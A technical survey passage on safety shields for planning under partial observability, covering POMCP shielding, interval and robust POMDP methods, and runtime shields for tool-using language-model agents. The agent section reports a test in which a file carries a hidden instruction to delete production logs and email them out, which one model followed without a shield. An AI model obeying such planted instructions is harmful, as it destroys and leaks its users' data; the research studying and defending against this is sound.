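Instead of learning a policy in advance, an agent can plan its next action just before taking it. Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning, or POMCP, does this by simulating thousands of possible futures. It approximates the belief by a set of particles, each of which is one possible state. For each simulation, it draws a particle, tries out a sequence of actions in a simulator and records the total reward in a search tree. The branches of the tree are histories of actions and observations. After history h, the simulation takes the action a with the highest value of

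V(ha) + c · √(ln N(h) / N(ha)),

where V(ha) is the average reward of earlier simulations that took a after h, and N counts how often the search has visited each history. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried, and c sets its weight. When the time is up, the agent takes the action with the highest V.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds a winning region to this search. With prior pruning, the planner removes unsafe actions from the root of the tree before the search starts. In the paper's example, a robot moves one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. It may be in the second or third cell of a row that has an obstacle in the fifth. Going east could take it to the third, fourth or fifth cell, so the planner removes "east".

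With on-the-fly backtracking, the planner also checks actions inside the simulations. Each time the simulator produces a new state, the planner adds it to the particles for that history. If the resulting set is not in the winning region, the planner removes the branch. This makes the reward estimates more realistic because they exclude futures in which the agent takes actions the shield would later block.

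The simulator needs reasonable probabilities to estimate rewards, but computing the winning region requires only the graph. Wrong probabilities would therefore reduce the agent's reward without making it unsafe, provided the planner knows the full support. Particles can miss unlikely states in the support. Suppose the corridor robot starts in place 1 or 2 with equal probability, p is 0.8, and it has gone right ten times without docking. The probability that it is still in place 1 is about 0.12%. If the planner draws 1,000 particles independently from this belief, there is a 29% chance that none of them is in place 1. The planner would then allow "left", and the robot could fall into the pit. With 10,000 particles, the chance of missing place 1 is about four in a million.

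Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for prior pruning. They call on-the-fly backtracking safe without giving the same warning, although its simulations may also miss an unlikely outcome. A planner that has the transition graph can avoid the problem by tracking the exact support alongside the particles.

### Planning with winning regions computed in parts

Computing one winning region for the whole model took more than an hour for three of the nine models that Sheng and colleagues tested. They therefore also divide the grid into rooms and compute a winning region for each, starting with the room that contains the goal. In a neighbouring room, an exit counts as a goal only if it leads to a place already known to be winning. They repeat this until no region changes. The compositional method of Carr and colleagues lacks a comparable check that the agent can continue from each local goal.

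A procedure that works room by room can miss winning places. In one example, a robot stands just inside a room and cannot safely go further, but it can return to the previous room and try again until an overshoot carries it past the dangerous spot. The place inside the room is winning only if the places outside it are, and vice versa, so the procedure cannot add any of them.

The table shows average returns over ten runs for six of the nine models. Reaching the goal earns 1,000, and "unsafe visits" is the average number of times the unshielded robot entered a bad state per run.

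| Model | States | No shield | Unsafe visits, no shield | Whole region, on the fly | Rooms, prior pruning | Rooms, on the fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(9) | 82 | 974 | 1.9 | 962 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuel(9,6) | 470 | 742 | 40.0 | 905 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel(12,8) | 1,081 | −199 | 192.1 | timed out | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks(6,3) | 4,157 | 1,001 | 0.7 | 1,021 | 841 | 1,062 |
| Rocks(8,4) | 37,000 | 1,013 | 0.5 | timed out | 407 | 1,092 |
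| Rocks(9,6) | 1.2 million | 1,008 | 1.9 | timed out | −119 | 540 |

No shielded run entered a bad state. Ten runs without a violation alone only show that the probability of one is below about 26%, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from the winning regions. Checking actions on the fly gave higher returns than prior pruning on every model, and often much higher. Shielding also improved the return in several cases, but roughly halved it on the largest model.

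Sheng and colleagues describe the extra planning time as negligible. Depending on the model, the shielded planner was between six times faster and about two and a half times slower per step, and its average time per step never exceeded about 1.4 seconds.

### Shields that accept some risk

A shield that allowed for everything a pedestrian might do would block most of a robot's moves in a crowd. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) guard only against the more likely movements. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will go, and the sizes of its recent errors determine a circle around each prediction that should contain the pedestrian with, for example, 95% probability. The planner then builds a shield that keeps every possible position of the robot outside these circles for the next few steps. The shield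 guarantees that the robot avoids the circles, but a pedestrian can still step out of one, so collisions are avoided only with a certain probability. They tested the method on a simulated robot with recorded pedestrian movements.

*Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli) builds a shield from expert-written rules instead of a winning region. An expert writes a rule with a free parameter, such as "move fast only if the path is clear with probability at least x". A solver then chooses x to match as many of the planner's past decisions as possible, within limits set by the expert. The shield applies the rules only to the next action, and it still allows an action if the belief narrowly misses the threshold.

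One test of the method used a standard problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Listening reveals the tiger's door with 85% accuracy, and the expert requires more than 90% confidence before the agent opens a door. Hearing the tiger twice on the same side gives 97% confidence, so the agent would meet the tiger about 3% of the time. A shield based on supports would never let the agent open a door, because no amount of listening can rule out the tiger being behind it.

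The rules can correct a faulty planner. When Mazzi and colleagues set one of POMCP's parameters badly wrong, the average return on the tiger problem was −4.2. The shield raised it to 3.7, the same as with the correct setting, although the solver had derived the thresholds from the faulty planner's decisions. But the method guarantees only that the agent approximately follows the rules, and it does not warn an expert who overlooks a danger.

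### Several agents with separate views

When several agents act at once, the safety of one agent's action can depend on what the others do. Suppose two robots face each other across a narrow doorway, and each can wait or go. They collide only if both go, so three of the four combinations are safe. If each robot's shield must prevent a collision whatever the other robot does, both robots have to wait forever. The designer can instead let one robot choose freely and make the other wait, but two independent shields can't allow all three safe combinations without also allowing the collision.

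*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes this problem for agents that see the state. In its solution, each agent commits to a rule, such as "the second robot always waits", and the other agents' shields rely on it. A program checks in advance that the rules together guarantee safety. During training, the agents try different sets of approved rules and learn which set earns the highest team reward.

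Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that each see only part of the state and cannot communicate. The designer describes which states are safe to enter next, in a description that can depend on the current state and include loops. A program builds a global shield from this description and a list of possible transitions. In each situation, the program picks the largest set of safe action combinations from which the agents can choose independently.

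Each agent then receives a local shield, which tracks all situations of the global shield that fit the agent's own observations. The local shield allows an action only if it is allowed in all of these situations. The true situation is always one of them, so the agents' combined choices are safe even if their information differs.

In a small example, two agents that observe nothing have to reach their targets without entering the same cell. The local shields follow a schedule of three steps, because a rule based on the latest observation would allow the same actions at every step. A model-checking program confirmed that the agents never collide or get stuck, whichever allowed actions they choose.

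Yang and Yoshida also tested agents that moved at random on 4 × 4 grids with nine obstacles. The cautious shield requires only that the next state be safe, while the flexible one also uses the agents' observations to select safe combinations. The view radius is how many cells away an agent can see.

| Agents | View radius | All reach targets, no shield | All reach targets, cautious shield | All reach targets, flexible shield | Stuck, flexible shield |
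|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 27.3% | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 27.3% | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 27.3% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 3.1% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 3.1% | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Without a shield, 73% of runs with two agents and 97% of runs with three ended in a collision. Both shields prevented all collisions. The cautious shield did so mostly by keeping the agents in place. The flexible shield let them move, but it often ran out of allowed actions when the agents saw little. These runs count as shield failures rather than collisions in the experiment, but real robots with no allowed action would still have to do something.

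Yang and Yoshida then trained two agents on a 3 × 3 grid. Unshielded agents collided less often as they learned but never stopped colliding entirely, even with a penalty for collisions. The flexible shield prevented all collisions and gave the highest success rates, whether the agents trained with it or received it only after training.

### Language-model agents that use tools

All of these experiments used simulated robots. Two papers from October 2026 apply lists of possible outcomes to software agents, in which a language model acts by calling tools, for example to delete a file or book a flight. Both papers report tests in simulated environments.

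In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) describe the state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. For each state and tool call, the engineer lists every state that could follow. As with an overapproximating model, the guarantee holds if the list includes extra states but not if it omits a possible one. The shield then uses records of past runs to bound the probability of each outcome, so it can allow a call with a small known risk. If the records contain too few examples of a call, the shield assumes the worst outcome on the list.

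Baheri and Wei tested their shield on a simulated file system, using records from 4,000 runs of a careful agent that had never done anything dangerous. A shield that treated the recorded frequencies as exact gave unseen outcomes probability zero, so it blocked nothing, and a hostile controller caused harm every time. Blocking every combination of state and action that occurred fewer than ten times in the records was safe but ruled out 80% of the combinations. Baheri and Wei's shield was equally safe and ruled out 4%.

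Seven controllers, six of them based on small open-weight language models, then ran for 150 episodes each. Without the shield, the share of harmful episodes ranged from 0% to 85%, depending on the controller. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes caused harm. In 39 of each controller's episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The largest model carried out this attack 31 times without the shield. With the shield, it never did, and it completed its proper task just as often. A smaller model's success rate rose from 3% to 39% because, after a blocked call, it went back to get the confirmation it had skipped. An agent can always hand over to a human, so it never gets stuck.

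The guarantee depends on choosing the right facts. When Baheri and Wei left out whether the agent had received confirmation, a statistical test showed that the next state depended on earlier history in four of seven cases. They point out that such a test can show that a set of facts is insufficient but cannot prove that it is sufficient.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written manual, such as a company's rules for business travel. A language model translates the manual into formal rules, and a program turns these into a game in which the environment may return any possible result of a tool call. The shield blocks calls after which the agent might no longer be able to comply, such as booking a flight before checking the distance. It also suggests calls that bring the agent closer to finishing and prevents the agent from stopping before it has completed the required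 steps. When guards only blocked calls, agents often kept repeating the blocked calls.

Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five attempts. On airline tasks, the shield raised this rate from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On banking tasks, it raised the rate from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1, an older model. The remaining failures are unsurprising because the shield relies on one language model to translate the manual and another to interpret the task and any tool results written in ordinary language. The shield will not enforce a rule that the translation omits.

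## What is lost without probabilities, and what probability bounds recover

A shield that uses belief supports blocks an action if it could be fatal in even one possible state, however unlikely that state is. If the agent's sensors are unreliable, the shield can end up blocking every action. Bounds on the probabilities can let the shield allow some of these actions, but its guarantee becomes weaker.

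### When a sensor can confuse any two states

In the corridor with a pit at each end, a robot without brakes has to go left or right at every step. It can stay safe forever if it sees its place, but not if it sees nothing. Suppose its sensor reports the correct place with probability 0.9998 and each of the other two places with probability 0.0001. If the robot goes left when the sensor reports place 3 and right otherwise, it soon moves back and forth between places 2 and 3. With p = 0.8, it falls from place 3 with probability 0.0002 · 0.8 = 0.00016 per step. Since it spends about half its time there, its chance of falling within 100 steps is about 0.8%.

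This sensor does not help the support-based shield. The sensor can give any report at any place, so no report removes a place from the support. The winning region is therefore empty, as it is for a robot without a sensor.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, object that a support does not distinguish a state with probability 0.49 from one with probability 0.0001. If the three places are equally likely and the sensor then reports place 3, the probability of place 1 is 0.0001, and going left is almost certainly correct. With a very poor sensor, the probability of place 1 might be 0.49, and going left would be correct only about half the time. The shield blocks "left" in both cases.

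The problem is common when a neural network interprets camera images, because it is hard to rule out any particular mistake. Suppose the network never mistakes place 1 for place 3 in 1,000 labelled images. A 95% confidence interval for the probability of this mistake still runs from 0 to about 0.0037, so a cautious engineer has to list it as possible, along with the mistakes for every other pair of places. If the engineer leaves out the mistakes that never occurred, the support may not contain the true state, and the shield may allow a fatal move.

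### When a guarantee of probability zero is worth the caution

The main reply to this objection is that a guarantee of probability zero does not depend on any estimated number. If rain makes the camera ten times less reliable, the guarantee still holds, provided the model already lists every mistake the camera can make.

Estimated error rates can mislead when conditions change like this or when errors are not independent. Suppose a sensor is wrong 1% of the time and the robot takes two readings in the same place. If the errors are independent, both readings are wrong with probability 0.01%. If a patch of glare causes both errors, the probability can be as high as 1%. A support contains the true state whether or not the errors are independent.

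An empty winning region also correctly answers the engineer's question, because no policy can guarantee that the robot stays between the two pits. Over 100,000 steps, the robot has a 99.97% chance of falling under the policy above. A less cautious shield cannot change this. The engineer has to add brakes, find a sensor that rules out some places for certain, or accept some risk. Deciding how much risk to accept requires probabilities.

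Supports are therefore more suitable if the agent runs for a long time, a single failure is unacceptable, or error rates may change in unknown ways. They work best with observations that rule out some states, such as a signal from a contact switch that cannot trigger in open space. Probability bounds are more useful if the task is short, a small failure rate is tolerable, and the engineer has labelled data from the conditions in which the agent will operate.

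### Bounding the belief

An interval model gives a lower and an upper bound for each probability instead of a single number. Scarbro and Mangal use an interval model for the perception system and assume that the engineer knows the transition probabilities exactly. They use labelled data to count how often the perception system produces each output in each state, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each probability. At any sample size, such an interval contains the true probability with at least the chosen confidence. If the error probabilities allowed for the intervals add up to 5%, the probability that all the intervals are correct is at least 95%.

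Since the sensor's error rates are uncertain, the same history can lead to many beliefs. The exact set of these beliefs can have a number of corner points that grows exponentially with the number of steps, so Scarbro and Mangal instead compute an envelope, a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. They find these bounds by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The envelope includes every belief that the permitted error rates could produce, but it may also include others.

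Their worked example has two states, and the system never moves between them. Before the observation, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The observation has a probability w₁ between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and a probability w₂ between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. If x is the old probability of state 1, the new one is

x · w₁ / (x · w₁ + (1 − x) · w₂).

This is smallest for x = 0.4, w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 0.4, which gives 0.28/0.52, or about 0.538. It is largest for x = 0.6, w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.2, which gives 0.54/0.62, or about 0.871. The new envelope for state 1 therefore runs from 0.538 to 0.871.

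The shield starts from a list of the actions that would be safe in each state if the agent could see which state it was in. An action's score is the total probability of the states in which it is safe, and the shield allows the action if its lowest score over the envelope is at least a threshold β. In the example, an action that is safe only in state 1 has a lowest score of 0.538, so the shield allows it if β is 0.5 but not if β is 0.6. An agent that used the midpoint of every interval would calculate a score of 0.727 and allow the action at either threshold. A support-based shield would block the action because state 2 is still possible.

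This test can lead to a dead end because actions are listed as safe on the assumption that the agent will see its state from then on. Suppose the robot between the two pits starts in place 2, p is 0.8 and its sensor has failed completely. It goes right and then left, and both moves pass the test with a score of 1. Its belief is then 0.16 for place 1, 0.68 for place 2 and 0.16 for place 3. Each move is now safe in only two of the three places and scores 0.84, so a shield with β = 0.95 blocks both and the robot is stuck.

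### Results on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal compared the envelope with a support-based shield and several other shields on four simulated systems. In TaxiNet, an aircraft uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway, and the error rates come from real data on autonomous taxiing. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole. Obstacle and Refuel are altered versions of grid worlds that Carr and colleagues used. For each system, the same trained controller chose the actions under every shield, and a random allowed action replaced any that the shield blocked.

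The table below gives the percentages of failed and stuck runs, in that order, from 200 runs per shield. In each run, the simulation drew the sensor's error rates at random from the intervals. The "one belief" shield uses a single estimate for each error rate. The "sampled beliefs" shield tracks a sample of 500 possible beliefs, so it can miss the worst one. For each shield with a threshold, the table shows the results for whichever of nine threshold values gave the fewest failures.

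| Benchmark | States | Observations | Supports | One belief | Sampled beliefs | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 | 16 | 9 / 91 | 35.5 / 15.5 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 25.5 / 21.5 |
| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | 1 / 99 | 16 / 52.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 5.5 / 80.5 |
| CartPole | 82 | 82 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | too slow |
| Refuel | 344 | 29 | too many supports | 0 / 84 | 0 / 100 | too slow |

On TaxiNet, the support-based winning region was empty and no run finished, while the envelope let 53% of runs finish safely. On Obstacle, where 50 states share three observations, the support-based shield left 99% of runs stuck, or 98% when Scarbro and Mangal searched for the most harmful error rates within the intervals. The envelope did only somewhat better, leaving about 80% stuck. On CartPole, a single observation nearly identifies the state, and all the shields that could run did about equally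 well.

The envelope prevented more failures than the single belief but also blocked more runs. With thresholds chosen to maximise safe completions instead, the single belief completed more runs safely, 63% against 53% on TaxiNet and 42% against 31% on Obstacle. On Refuel, a shield that ignored history completed 97% of runs safely and failed in 3%.

These failure rates may be too low, because a stuck run ends in the simulation and so cannot fail later, whereas a real aircraft would keep rolling. Choosing the best of nine thresholds on the same 200 runs also makes the results look slightly better than they are. On TaxiNet, the envelope failed in 25.5% of runs with β = 0.9 but in 34% with the stricter β = 0.95. The difference may be due to chance or to the random replacement actions. Either rate would be far too high for a real aircraft. Scarbro and Mangal attribute much of the remaining risk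 to the camera, which often leaves several positions plausible.

The comparison with supports also has limits. Scarbro and Mangal built the support-based shield from a model with a single estimate for each error rate, not from a list of every possible mistake. Such an estimate can be zero for a mistake that the simulation allowed, which would explain why some supports stopped including the true state. On TaxiNet, the winning region was empty, so the avoid guarantee covered no runs.

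Scarbro and Mangal made the two benchmarks harder than the originals by adding sensor noise. In Refuel, they also hid whether the agent had crashed and whether it had any fuel left, because a trained agent solved the original almost perfectly without a shield. The results therefore do not contradict those of Carr and colleagues, whose shields worked well on the original versions.

Another way to make a support-based shield less cautious is to drop unlikely states. A conformal predictor turns the output of a perception system into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield allows only actions that are safe in every state in the set. On TaxiNet with simulated camera data, 12.5% of runs with such a shield failed and 85.5% got stuck at a confidence level of 99.5%. At 95%, no runs got stuck but 75% failed. On the same data, 32% of runs with the envelope failed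 and 46% got stuck at the threshold that gave the fewest failures. Scarbro and Mangal suggest that the conformal shield was worse at balancing failures against stuck runs because it does not use earlier observations or the differences in probability within each set.

The envelope is slow to compute. A decision on TaxiNet took 83 milliseconds on average with the envelope, compared with about 9 microseconds with a single belief. The sampled beliefs took 21 milliseconds on TaxiNet and 384 milliseconds on Refuel.

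### How the guarantee weakens over time

If the intervals are correct, each action that the envelope shield allows is safe with probability at least β. Suppose an action that is safe in the current state keeps the system safe for one step with probability at least γ. The probability of staying safe for H steps is then at least

(β · γ)ᴴ.

In all four benchmarks, γ was 1. With β = 0.95, the guarantee is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, for the 20 steps of TaxiNet, 0.28 for the 25 steps of Obstacle, and practically zero for 1,000 steps. In the actual runs at the same β, 66% of TaxiNet runs and 94% of Obstacle runs did not fail, although some were stuck.

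An engineer who wants to guarantee 99% safety over 20 steps needs a β of about 0.9995. Raising β makes the test more like one based on supports. With β = 1, the shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state to which some belief in the envelope gives positive probability, so almost no actions are allowed again.

### Spending a fixed amount of risk

The guarantee weakens because the shield permits the same risk at every step, however much risk the agent has already taken. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead limit the total risk, for example to 5% for the whole run. Their agents see the state but do not know the transition probabilities, so the intervals bound those probabilities.

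They first bound the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee from each state. Let V(s) be the smallest probability of ever entering a bad state from s when an opponent picks the worst probabilities within the intervals. It is 1 for bad states, and for every other state it satisfies

V(s) = minₐ max_P Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′.

The shield then tracks a violation budget, which is the risk the agent may still take. Before each action, the agent assigns a new budget to every possible next state. Each new budget must be at least V(s′), because the agent could not keep to a smaller one. The average of the new budgets must not exceed the current budget, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals.

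Suppose a robot has a budget of 0.05, and a shortcut leads into a pit with probability between 0.01 and 0.03. All other actions are safe. The pit has a budget of 1, because the violation has already happened there. If v is the budget after the robot survives the shortcut, the shield requires

0.03 · 1 + 0.97 · v ≤ 0.05,

so v can be at most 0.0206. This is too little to take a second shortcut for certain. The robot may still take it with probability 0.0206/0.03, or about 69%, and choose a safe action otherwise. Its total risk is then at most 5%, however long the run continues.

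Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows meets the limit. They also prove that a shield using the exact V excludes no policy that meets the limit for all probabilities in the intervals. The agent therefore loses freedom only because the intervals are wide, and more data narrows them.

### Intervals that start at zero

An interval that includes 0, such as [0, 0.3], leaves open whether the transition exists, so the model does not determine the graph. The transition belongs in the graph if its true probability is positive, even if only 0.001, but not if it is 0.

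This matters most for reaching a goal. Suppose the corridor robot can see that it is in place 3, and "right" takes it to the dock with a probability between 0.01 and 0.3 and otherwise leaves it where it is. It can dock almost surely by trying repeatedly. If the lower bound is 0 instead, the door to the dock may be locked, and the highest probability of docking that the robot can guarantee drops from 1 to 0. Lowering the bound from 0.02 to 0.01 would only make docking take longer in the worst case.

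In the terminology of incomplete models, a transition with a positive upper probability bound is a may transition, and one with a positive lower bound is also a must transition. A transition with probability bounds [0, 0.3] is therefore a may transition but not a must transition.

Much of the research excludes intervals with a lower bound of zero and a positive upper bound. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) permits only exact zeros and intervals with a positive lower bound. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumption. All the systems such a model describes therefore have the same graph. An engineer can write the model without knowing the exact probabilities, but must first decide which transitions exist.

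If a transition occurs once in 1,000 samples, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its probability starts at about 0.000025, which is above zero, so the transition belongs in the graph. But the upper bound for an unseen transition stays above zero however many samples are taken.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore rely on a known p_min to complete the graph. For each state and action, they add up the lower bounds on the probabilities of the successors that have occurred. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, any other successor would have a probability below p_min, so the engineer can remove the rest.

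This test can need more data than simply looking for a missing transition. Suppose p_min is 0.01, and "right" in place 1 leads to place 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot in place 1. With 95% intervals, the two lower bounds add up to more than 0.99 only after about 25,000 samples, because the test also requires precise estimates of the probabilities of the two known successors. About 300 samples would give a 95% chance of seeing any particular third successor.

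### Known graphs, unknown graphs and single estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields in six simulated environments. One used the true probabilities, and one used single estimates from samples. The other two used intervals, one with a known graph and one with an unknown graph and a known p_min. The number of samples per state and action ranged from 10 to 20,000.

The environments were two versions each of a media player that manages its buffer, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, where the agent collects coins while avoiding a ghost. In standard Pacman, the agent had to avoid the ghost with at least 95% probability. The coins can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways, but they do not affect safety, so the engineer only has to learn a model of the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost, which has 4,624 states.

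Both interval shields met the required safety level wherever the engineer could construct them. With few samples, they were cautious and earned less reward. With more samples, they approached the shield that used the true probabilities. The shield that used single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. It treats each estimate as exact, even when a few lucky samples make a dangerous action look safe.

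With very few samples, the intervals could be so wide that no policy met the limit in the worst case, leaving no shield to test. If the graph was unknown, the engineer also needed enough samples to find every transition in it.

Knowing the graph also makes the intervals somewhat narrower. The basic bomb grid has 225 cells and five actions. With an unknown graph, the engineer needs an interval for each of the 225 × 225 × 5 = 253,125 combinations of cell, next cell and action. With a known graph, each action in a cell has at most five successors, so the engineer needs at most 5,625 intervals. If the engineer spreads a total error probability of 5% evenly over the intervals, those for the unknown graph are roughly 17% wider. The larger benefit of the known graph is that the engineer does not have to rule out unseen transitions.

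Each safety rate in the evaluation came from 15 episodes and three random seeds, which makes at most 45 episodes. That is too few to reliably distinguish a safety rate of 95% from one of 90%. The clearest evidence for the interval shields is therefore the proof, which assumes that the samples come from the true system or an accurate simulator.

### Who picks the probabilities, and when

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield assumes that an opponent picks the worst probabilities in the intervals. Models with such an opponent are called robust MDPs, or robust POMDPs if the state is hidden. A policy's guaranteed result is its result against this opponent. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the policy does at least as well in the true system. However, the guaranteed result can depend on whether the opponent picks the probabilities once or at every step.

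*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, so the opponent should choose it once. Wind changes during the flight, so the opponent should be able to choose again at every step. The paper also describes intermediate cases, such as a city that may try out different places for its drone monitors before settling on permanent ones.

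If the agent sees the state and the probability intervals for different states and actions are independent, the best reward it can guarantee is the same whether the opponent chooses the probabilities once or at every step, at least for tasks with a deadline or discounted rewards. Some memoryless policy is then best for the agent, so the opponent gains nothing by changing its choice. An agent that cannot see the state generally needs memory, and the opponent can exploit this by adapting to what has happened so far. In an example by Bovy and colleagues, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 66⅔ if the opponent chooses once, but only 65½ if it chooses at every step.

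The order of moves can matter even more. In another example, a single probability between 0.1 and 0.9 determines the results of two actions in opposite ways. If the opponent sees the agent's action first, it picks 0.1 against one action and 0.9 against the other, and the agent can guarantee only 30. If the opponent has to choose first, its best choice is 0.5, and the agent then picks an action at random and can guarantee 150.

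Letting the opponent choose anew at every step is valid but cautious for a safety guarantee, because the opponent could always repeat the same choice. Scarbro and Mangal do this partly so that the shield can update its envelope step by step instead of reprocessing the whole history. To estimate the effect on TaxiNet, they compared the lowest scores in the envelope with those in samples of possible beliefs. On average, the envelope's score for an action was 0.048 lower than in samples with changing error rates and 0.063 lower than in samples with fixed ones. Protecting against changing rates therefore accounted for only about a quarter of the 0.063 difference.

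If every possible transition has a positive lower bound on its probability, the timing of the opponent's choices does not affect whether the agent can meet the avoid and reach-avoid requirements. The graph is the same at every step, and the earlier proof that the agent almost surely reaches the goal uses only the smallest positive probability. The opponent's choices matter only when the engineer wants to guarantee a reward or a probability threshold.

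### Computing robust policies when the state is hidden

Two earlier methods let the opponent choose the probabilities once, before the agent acts. *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (2020) computes memoryless policies, and *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2020) adds a fixed number of memory states. Bovy and colleagues classify four other methods as letting the opponent choose at every step. One of these four describes a fixed but unknown model but solves the version where the probabilities can change, so its results may be more cautious than the problem requires.

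Galesloot and colleagues compute a policy for one choice of probabilities within the intervals, look for probabilities that are especially bad for this policy, train on those next, and repeat. A neural network learns the policy, and a program converts it into a controller with finitely many memory states. This conversion makes it possible to compute a guaranteed bound on the controller's worst-case cost, whereas engineers can only estimate a neural network's cost by simulation.

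The tests covered four problems, including one in which an aircraft has to avoid another whose pilot responds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. The median worst-case cost was 103.3, compared with 116.0 for the earlier method with a fixed number of memory states. Even an agent that saw the full state could not guarantee a cost below 94.2. The earlier method did better on one problem, Intercept, when it used three memory states. Its results were worse with nine, possibly because the larger optimisation problem has more poor solutions in which the algorithm can get stuck.

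These methods minimise an expected cost, so an engineer who also needs the avoid requirement has to combine them with a shield. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) instead addresses requirements on the whole run, such as visiting a goal infinitely often, by modelling the problem as a game in which an opponent chooses the uncertain probabilities.
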